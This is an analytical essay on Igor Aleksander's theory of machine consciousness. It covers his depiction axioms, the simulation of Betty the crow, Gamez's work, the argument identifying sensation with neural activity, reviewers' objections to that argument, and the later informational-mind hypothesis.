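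None of these machines covered emotion. The tutorial lists models of emotion as future work, and the 2005 calculation about pizza and pasta was a step toward them. In 2009 Aleksander still described emotion and volition (his later name for planning) as topics of current research, so by his own account he published the book before he had a machine that met all five axioms.

Aleksander also wanted robots, not only simulations, because a robot has a real room to depict. In the 2009 paper, he writes that a system that exists entirely inside a computer can be conscious only of other virtual things in the computer.

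### Betty the crow

The 2009 paper describes a simulation of Betty, a crow at Oxford University that could make tools. The network is a square of 144 by 144 neurons, and each of its states is a black-and-white picture of the same size. Aleksander trained it iconically on a sequence of pictures that starts with a bendable rod and a food canister in a jar, then shows the tool being made and the food removed. After training, the first picture alone triggered the rest of the sequence inside the network. Aleksander interprets this as imagining a future action. Once the crow has emptied the jar, the new input triggers a different internal sequence, in which the crow takes no action.

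The description of the simulation contains two slips. Aleksander gives the number of neurons as 2,076, but 144 × 144 is 20,736, so he probably dropped a digit. Each neuron has 288 inputs in the main text but 144 in the caption, with half coming from the picture and half from the network in both cases. The principle works with either number, though anyone repeating the simulation would have to choose one. Either way, a complete lookup table would be far too large for any computer (about 5 × 10⁸⁶ entries for 288 inputs), so the software must store only the training patterns and compare new inputs with them.

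Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported the original experiment in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002). They put food in a small bucket inside a vertical tube and gave Betty and a male, Abel, a straight wire and a hooked one. When Abel took the hook away, Betty bent the straight wire and used it to lift the bucket. The researchers then offered only straight wire, and she bent it and retrieved the food in nine of ten valid trials. She had used hooks before but, as far as the researchers knew, had never seen anyone bend a wire.

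The simulated network recalls the solution from a previous successful trial, but Betty had no such trial to recall when she bent her first wire. Replay might explain how she repeated the trick, but not how she made the first hook, which is what made her famous. Christian Rutz and colleagues (2016), in *Tool Bending in New Caledonian Crows*, later found that wild crows of her species bend plant stems when they make tools. Betty may have adapted this habit to wire. Aleksander's network would need to make the same transfer, and he didn't test whether it could.

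The simulation shows that a network can learn a sequence of pictures, replay it from the first one and stop when the situation changes. It doesn't show the network choosing between plans, because the network has learned only one thing to do with the rod. Aleksander calls its states "quasi-phenomenal" because they give a third-person view of the scene and aren't meant to explain first-person experience. The simulation therefore has a sort of imagination but lacks presence, which he considers fundamental.

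### Gamez's classification and his spiking network

In his review of the field, Gamez divides research on machine consciousness into four areas. Researchers may try to reproduce the behaviour that people associate with consciousness, model cognitive features such as imagination and emotion, copy an architecture proposed as a cause or correlate of human consciousness, or make a machine that really has experiences. A project can belong to several areas at once, but success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. Gamez argues that a model of fear need not involve real fear, just as a computer model of the price of gold contains no gold.

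Gamez places the axioms among the cognitive features and the kernel simulations among the copied architectures. He adds that the simulations have the potential for real experience "according to the axiomatic theory", so someone who rejects the theory can accept every result from the simulations and still think that the machines feel nothing. He also credits the simulations with more than the 2004 tutorial does, describing them as minimal implementations of all five axioms.

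In his thesis, which Aleksander examined, Gamez applied the axioms to a machine of his own. A network of 17,544 simulated neurons, which communicated in brief pulses, controlled the eye movements of a virtual robot. The network learned how eye movements changed what the robot saw. When an object triggered a negative response in its "emotion" layer, the network cut off its sensory input and motor output and tried out eye movements internally. Once it found one with a positive result, it moved the eye.

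Gamez found at least a minimal version of each axiom in the network. He was least sure about emotion, because the emotion layer did not represent the state of the robot's body. He concluded that, on Aleksander's theory, the network probably had "a very simple form of consciousness", though one further from ours than that of Nagel's bat. Conscious Entities (2012), a philosophy blog, describes another model, by Starzyk and Prasad, that starts from the axioms. Starzyk and Prasad still thought the field lacked a physical description of consciousness to build on.

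Gamez used mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one signal from another, to decide which neurons were depictive. He scored each neuron by the lower of two values, the information it shared with the sensory input and the information it shared with the signals about eye position. He justified taking the minimum with an example in which a neuron with 1,000 units of visual information and 0.1 of motor information works much like a camera, while one with 10 of each is closer to a gaze-locked cell. Adding the values gives 1,000.1 for the first and 20 for the second, and multiplying them gives 100 for both. Taking the minimum gives 0.1 and 10, which correctly ranks the second neuron as more depictive.

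The measure still doesn't capture all of what Aleksander means by locking. Suppose a light is on half the time and the eye points left half the time, independently. A neuron that fires only when both are true shares about 0.31 bits of information with each signal, and so does a neuron that fires when either is true. Gamez's score is therefore the same for both neurons. But only the first is locked in the sense that depiction requires, because the second would respond to a leftward gaze in total darkness.

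Even so, Gamez's analysis produced definite predictions that other theories contradict. Aleksander's theory placed the conscious activity in the two layers that combined colour with eye movement. Gamez also applied Giulio Tononi's theory, which links consciousness to how well a system integrates information, and it placed the conscious activity in a group of 91 neurons. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory, as Gamez formalised it, placed it in groups that included parts of the emotion layer. The network can't be asked which prediction is right, but experiments might be able to test similar disagreements about a human brain.

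### What Aleksander claims for his machines

According to Harris, the book starts by predicting that people will build conscious machines. Aleksander had some support for this. In 2001, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists at a workshop in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, agreed that no known law forbids subjective feelings in artefacts. But this conclusion is weak, because many things that no law forbids never happen, and the 21 participants could not agree on a definition of consciousness.

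In the more guarded 2009 paper, Aleksander writes that it is wrong to pretend that a machine "is conscious like a living organism, not to mention a human". He adds that nobody can license an engineer to call a machine conscious, so engineers should justify the word by the understanding or practical benefit it brings. He had already written in 2007 that complex autonomous systems may need "a non-living form of consciousness".

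These statements are compatible with the book if consciousness comes in living and non-living forms. They also resemble Aleksander's position in the 1994 article, where he called artificial consciousness an "explanatory metaphor". But a machine that is conscious only metaphorically has no experiences, whereas a non-living form of consciousness would presumably involve some. Aleksander uses both ideas without making clear which he means.

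Aleksander's other prediction, that these machines will pass any test meant to refute their consciousness, is less convincing. In 2009 he accepted that no measurement of behaviour can reveal consciousness, because a programmer could produce any conscious behaviour with a list of instructions. Passing every behavioural test would therefore be very little evidence that a machine is conscious. He proposed displaying the machine's inner states on a screen and comparing them with what people find by introspection. The display could show that a network holds a detailed picture of a crow's jar and rod, but the person at the screen is the one who sees it as a picture.

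## The claim that sensation is neural activity, and the reviewers' objections

Aleksander's screen displays the activity of a network. It would also display a sensation only if the sensation and the activity were the same thing, as he argues in the book. This claim is his answer to what the philosopher David Chalmers called the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why brain activity comes with experience.

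The computer scientist Drew McDermott uses colour to explain the problem. He might be able to build a computer that tells red things from green ones, but it seems at first that neither colour would look any particular way to the computer, whereas red looks a certain way to him. An engineer could trace the signals that make the machine sort the objects, and a physiologist might one day do the same for a person who stops at a red light. Chalmers thinks such an account would still leave out why red looks like anything. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Conscious Brain* (2013) quotes his conclusion in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that no wholly physical explanation can account for the emergence of conscious experience.

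In his 2009 paper, Aleksander describes the problem as one of proof. He reads Chalmers as saying that science can find correlations between the body and subjective experience but can't prove that the physical implies the subjective. This may be why Aleksander's own answer is an argument about implication.

### The argument and its premises

Harris quotes the argument from page 149 of the book. It has two premises and a conclusion:

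1. A personal sensation implies some brain activity.
2. This brain activity implies the sensation.
3. The sensation and the brain activity are therefore identical.

The first premise is the least controversial, and Chalmers need not dispute it, but Aleksander's support for it is thin. Harris quotes him as saying that neurons are so fast and so numerous that they are "credibly responsible" for whatever makes up consciousness (p. 164). The number of neurons alone can't explain consciousness, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and people born without one are still conscious.

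The word "some" is also a problem. Suppose a person sees the same shade of red on Monday and Tuesday, with slightly different patterns of firing. The sensation implies some activity on both days, but it doesn't imply Monday's pattern, because the sensation occurred on Tuesday without that pattern. For the implication to hold in both directions, Aleksander needs a single kind of activity that is present whenever the sensation is, so he has to say what the two patterns have in common.

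The second premise needs much more support. In the AISB paper, Aleksander and his co-authors write that if sensation implies mechanism, it "at least seems feasible to assume" that mechanism implies sensation. This doesn't follow. Being a dog implies being a mammal, but most mammals aren't dogs. Similarly, in their own theory imagination requires feedback, but a thermostat has feedback and presumably imagines nothing.

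A few lines later, they say they don't claim their mechanisms are sufficient. But if the mechanisms aren't sufficient, their presence doesn't imply the sensation. Aleksander could reconcile the two statements by saying that the five mechanisms aren't sufficient but the brain's total activity is. Most materialists would agree. The second premise would then be about an activity that nobody has fully described, and an engineer couldn't use it to determine whether a particular network feels anything.

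### From equivalence to identity

Even if both premises are true, two-way implication establishes only equivalence, not the identity Aleksander claims when he writes, "This, in mathematics is not a correlation it is an identity". For example, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but its sides are not its angles.

Aleksander's engineering background may explain the slip. In digital logic, if A implies B and B implies A, an engineer can write A = B and swap one for the other, because the variables can differ only in whether they are true or false. A sensation and a pattern of firing might differ in other ways, even if each implies the other.

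Even a perfect correlation between neural activity and sensation would also not prove that they are the same thing. *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* by Chalmers starts from the idea of a neural system whose state "correlates directly with states of consciousness". Chalmers could accept both of Aleksander's premises as laws of nature and still hold that experience is something further, which those laws connect to the brain. Aleksander could reply that he means a stronger kind of implication, as when being a triangle implies having three sides. But Chalmers denies that brain activity implies sensation in this sense, so Aleksander would be assuming what he needs to prove.

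### Water and H2O

The identity claim is better defended by what it explains than by an attempt at proof. In *Last great mystery is in the grey cells*, Blackmore (2005) reports Aleksander as saying that mechanism and sensation are as inseparable as H2O and water. He is therefore looking for the neural identity of being conscious, not for its neural correlates. Chemists accepted that water is H2O because this explained a great deal, such as why an electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen. They didn't deduce it from the two always occurring together, and once they had accepted it, they no longer had to ask why water accompanies H2O.

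The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended the identity of sensations and brain processes in 1959 partly because it was simpler than the alternatives. Aleksander and his co-authors come close to this argument in the AISB paper, where they call it "unnecessary" to seek a science that separates sensation from the action of its mechanism. This is a much better argument than the one about implication, because they don't present it as a deduction.

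The claim that sensation is neural activity also has a practical advantage, which Blackmore shows by reviewing the book together with one by the psychologist Jeffrey Gray. Gray thought that the brain creates qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, as something additional to its other functions, so he had to explain why they evolved. He ruled out fast action, since a tennis player hits the ball back long before she can have consciously seen it coming, and proposed instead that consciousness detects errors late and improves future actions. Blackmore points out that if experience is brain activity, it needs no separate purpose, because natural selection favours the activity for what it does.

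The comparison with water has another weakness. Chemists can use the attraction between H2O molecules to explain why water is liquid at room temperature and why ice floats, but no one can yet explain in this way why a certain pattern of neural firing looks red and not green. Aleksander's idea of depiction could still explain something about the layout of experience, such as why the ear seems to stay still when the gaze moves.

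In the 2004 tutorial, Aleksander notes that his theory echoes Chalmers's "structural coherence", the principle that the structure of experience corresponds to the structure of the information the brain uses to control behaviour. Chalmers can accept this principle and still deny that sensation is neural activity, since two different things can have the same structure. The case for the identity is only as good as the explanations it makes possible, and Aleksander explains where things appear to be located far better than he explains what they feel like.

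Blackmore also reports a blunter argument, that denying that sensation is neural activity amounts to believing in ghosts. This is unfair to Chalmers, who thinks experience is an additional feature of the natural world, not a spirit inhabiting the body.

### What machines do to the identity claim

The claim that sensation is identical to neural activity is hard to reconcile with Aleksander's ambition to build conscious machines. If a sensation of red is identical both to certain activity in brain cells and to certain activity in a silicon chip, then the two activities must be identical to each other. They aren't, because one consists of charged atoms crossing cell membranes and the other of currents in transistors. To keep both the identity claim and the possibility of conscious machines, Aleksander has to identify the sensation with something the brain and the chip share, such as an organised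 pattern of states.

By 2009 Aleksander was moving in that direction. His paper of that year uses the idea of a virtual machine, which an engineer can study without reference to the hardware it runs on. He suggests that consciousness may be virtual in this way, with the brain as its hardware, and welcomes the idea because it loosens the "overtight" tie that physicalist philosophy makes between mental states and their physical basis. He adds that an infinity of physical structures could support the same virtual machine. This is a sensible revision for someone who wants to build conscious robots, but it is no longer the view that sensation is neural activity in the sense in which water is H2O, since water has only one chemical formula.

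### Why depictions and not other representations?

Blackmore objects that Aleksander never explains what it means for sensation to be neural activity, or why the contents of depictions become subjective experiences when the contents of other representations don't. Her objections are worth taking seriously partly because she doesn't share Chalmers's view. She has argued that consciousness is an illusion, so one might expect her to welcome a book that posits nothing beyond brain activity.

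Aleksander can explain how depictions differ from other representations, and why they would make a world seem to be "out there" if there is any experience of it, but he cannot explain why there is an experience. In the AISB paper, he and his co-authors state that people experience only what their brains depict, and call this "the main tenet of the axiomatic approach". This tenet restates the claim that Blackmore wants explained.

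They could still support it with evidence that the brain's unconscious representations aren't depictive. In his 2014 review, Gamez proposes a comparison of this sort, using the example of people who drive without being conscious of it. Their brains must still represent the road and the steering wheel, but he suggests that these representations may lack depiction or some other feature that Aleksander thinks consciousness requires.

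This would be a fair test, but driving looks like a hard case for the theory. A driver whose eyes move between the mirror and the road has to keep track of where the road is, which is what depiction is for. If the driver's unconscious representations turn out to be depictive, Aleksander could appeal to the attention axiom and say the driver wasn't attending to them. But then depiction wouldn't be enough for experience, and he would need to explain why adding attention produces it.

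### Two kinds of illusion

Blackmore also accuses Aleksander of getting into "a fearful muddle" when he rejects the idea that consciousness is an illusion. She thinks he confuses two kinds of illusion. In an ordinary visual illusion, a person is wrong about the world, as when two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. According to the "grand illusion" theory, people are wrong about their own experience, because they believe they have a continuous stream of rich, detailed representations when they have only fleeting scraps of perception.

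Aleksander at least knew the literature, since Leggett says that the book's fifth chapter uses Alva Noë's *Is the Visual World a Grand Illusion?* as a touchstone. The AISB paper, whose title describes a model "that shuns illusions", doesn't help because the illusion it discusses is Wegner's illusion of conscious will. Showing that a wish can cause an action wouldn't show that people see as much as they think they do.

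The grand illusion matters a great deal to Aleksander's theory because depiction is supposed to explain how a person has more of a face in view than the fovea can cover. If people never have that much in view, the theory explains something that doesn't happen. Aleksander can point to imagination as evidence that the brain retains something, but what it retains may be sketchy. For example, many people can picture a tiger but couldn't count its stripes.

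The grand illusion theory would also undermine Aleksander's reliance on introspection. If people can be badly wrong about their own experience, the axioms may describe only what they believe about it. He could limit himself to explaining why people give the reports they do, which would still be a useful project for an engineer. But he would then have to say whether neural activity is identical to the rich experience people report or to the sparse experience they really have.

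Harris has a different worry, that identifying sensation with neural activity would make consciousness difficult to distinguish from an illusion, and he quotes Blackmore's remark about the muddle in support. But identifying water with H2O didn't show that water is unreal. If a pain is a pattern of neural activity, the pain is as real as the activity. Harris's worry is better directed at theories like Blackmore's.

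### "Generates" and "supports"

Blackmore's last complaint is that Aleksander claims mechanism and experience are the same thing, but still writes that the brain "generates" or "supports" consciousness, as if it were "a mysterious added extra". Nothing generates itself, so this wording does conflict with his claim.

Aleksander uses the same words in his papers. In the AISB paper, he and his co-authors go from a sensation to its "generating mechanism" and refer to brain areas that "support consciousness". In the tutorial, he asks which mechanisms could "support" the inner sensations in his axioms. He isn't unusual in this. Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, report that researchers often treat the neural correlates of consciousness as its causes.

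This is the easiest of Blackmore's objections to answer. A network's wiring causes its pattern of firing, and Aleksander could say that only the firing is the sensation. The wiring would then generate the sensation without being identical to it, much as a guitar string generates a sound that consists of vibrations in the air. The AISB paper's phrase about the "action" of a mechanism fits this reading, but Aleksander would have to stop saying that the mechanism itself is the sensation.

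### The reviewers' verdicts

Blackmore thought Aleksander's most important contribution was to consider how a machine could be conscious and what would make it so, but he didn't convince her that depiction was the answer. She praised Gray's book more highly, calling it "superb", though she thought his theory left the central mystery unsolved.

Harris liked the book's straightforward approach and Aleksander's willingness to weigh rival views. He says Aleksander considers Chalmers carefully and finds "points of distant agreement, or at least tolerance". But he thought readers might wonder what conclusion they had reached after the discussion of Chalmers, Wittgenstein and others. According to Harris, the book's last paragraph returns to what motivates Aleksander, the view that consciousness is not mystical, that people can understand it in mathematical, logical and engineering terms, and that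 machines are therefore surely capable of it. The conclusion about machines is another leap, because a model need not contain what it models, just as a model of the gold price contains no gold.

Leggett found the book informative and entertaining, though he expected much of it to be familiar to interdisciplinary researchers. He describes Aleksander's defence against Chalmers as "quite a ride". Overall, he thought that the book "will be useful to some" as a broad survey of consciousness, mainly from the side of science. He would rather read someone like the philosopher Andy Clark, who draws a less distinct line between biology and technology.

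### The informational mind

Aleksander developed the theory further with Helen Morton in *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012). Their "informational mind" hypothesis, which Gamez quotes in his review, equates a mind with the organised states of specialised parts of a neural brain, living or artificial. The brain acquires these states through iconic learning. The specialised parts must compensate for the body's movements, as in depiction, and have a high level of information integration, a notion that Aleksander and Morton took from Tononi's theory.

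Integration in this sense combines uniqueness and indivisibility. A state is more unique the more alternatives it rules out. Learning the state of one neuron that is equally likely to be on or off gives 1 bit of information. Four such neurons have 16 possible states, so learning their state gives 4 bits. A state is indivisible to the extent that the neurons produce it by acting on one another. If the four neurons were unconnected, their state would still be highly unique but not at all indivisible.

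Training reduces the information in the neurons' state but makes them influence one another more. If the four neurons learn one pattern so well that they spend half their time in it and divide the rest equally among the other 15, finding out their state gives about 3 bits on average instead of 4. Gamez notes that it isn't clear where the best balance lies. Tononi's algorithms are meant to find it, but they are impractical for systems of more than about 20 elements. The models in *Aristotle's Laptop* typically have a layer of 98 by 98 neurons, or 9,604. Gamez and Aleksander had published a different measure, called liveliness, in 2011 to get around this problem.

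Tononi also makes an identity claim, that consciousness is integrated information. Gamez objects that the internal states of a stone, and of a brain in deep sleep, have some integration, so Tononi would have to call both conscious. Tononi can't answer this by setting a minimum level, because if consciousness is integration, a small amount of integration is a small amount of consciousness. Aleksander and Morton can answer the objection about the stone more easily, because a stone's states are unlikely to be depictive.

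Gamez also prefers their account of what people experience. Tononi represents the contents of consciousness as a shape in a space with many dimensions, but this doesn't explain why experience is so closely tied to the senses. If the brain learns its states from sensory input, even hallucinations should consist of familiar sounds and colours, as they do.

To test the hypothesis, Gamez would compare conscious brain states with unconscious ones and check whether the proposed features appear only in the conscious ones. A positive result would still be a correlation, so Chalmers could accept it. It also would not show whether a machine could be conscious, because biological neurons might be necessary too. In that case, a computer with an informational mind would feel nothing. Gamez thinks it would be very difficult to design an experiment that separated the informational features from the brain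 tissue.

His most serious objection concerns learning. Suppose a network learns a series of pictures, and an engineer copies it and runs both networks without input. They go through the same states, so presumably they are equally conscious, although the copy never learned anything. If a sensation is just the activity, as Aleksander argued in 2005, the network's history can't matter. Aleksander and Morton could drop learning from the definition and treat it as the usual way brains acquire such states. But Gamez thinks the states they describe plausibly count as meaningful information, and not mere data, partly because they are related to the world, and the copy's states have that relation only through the original network.
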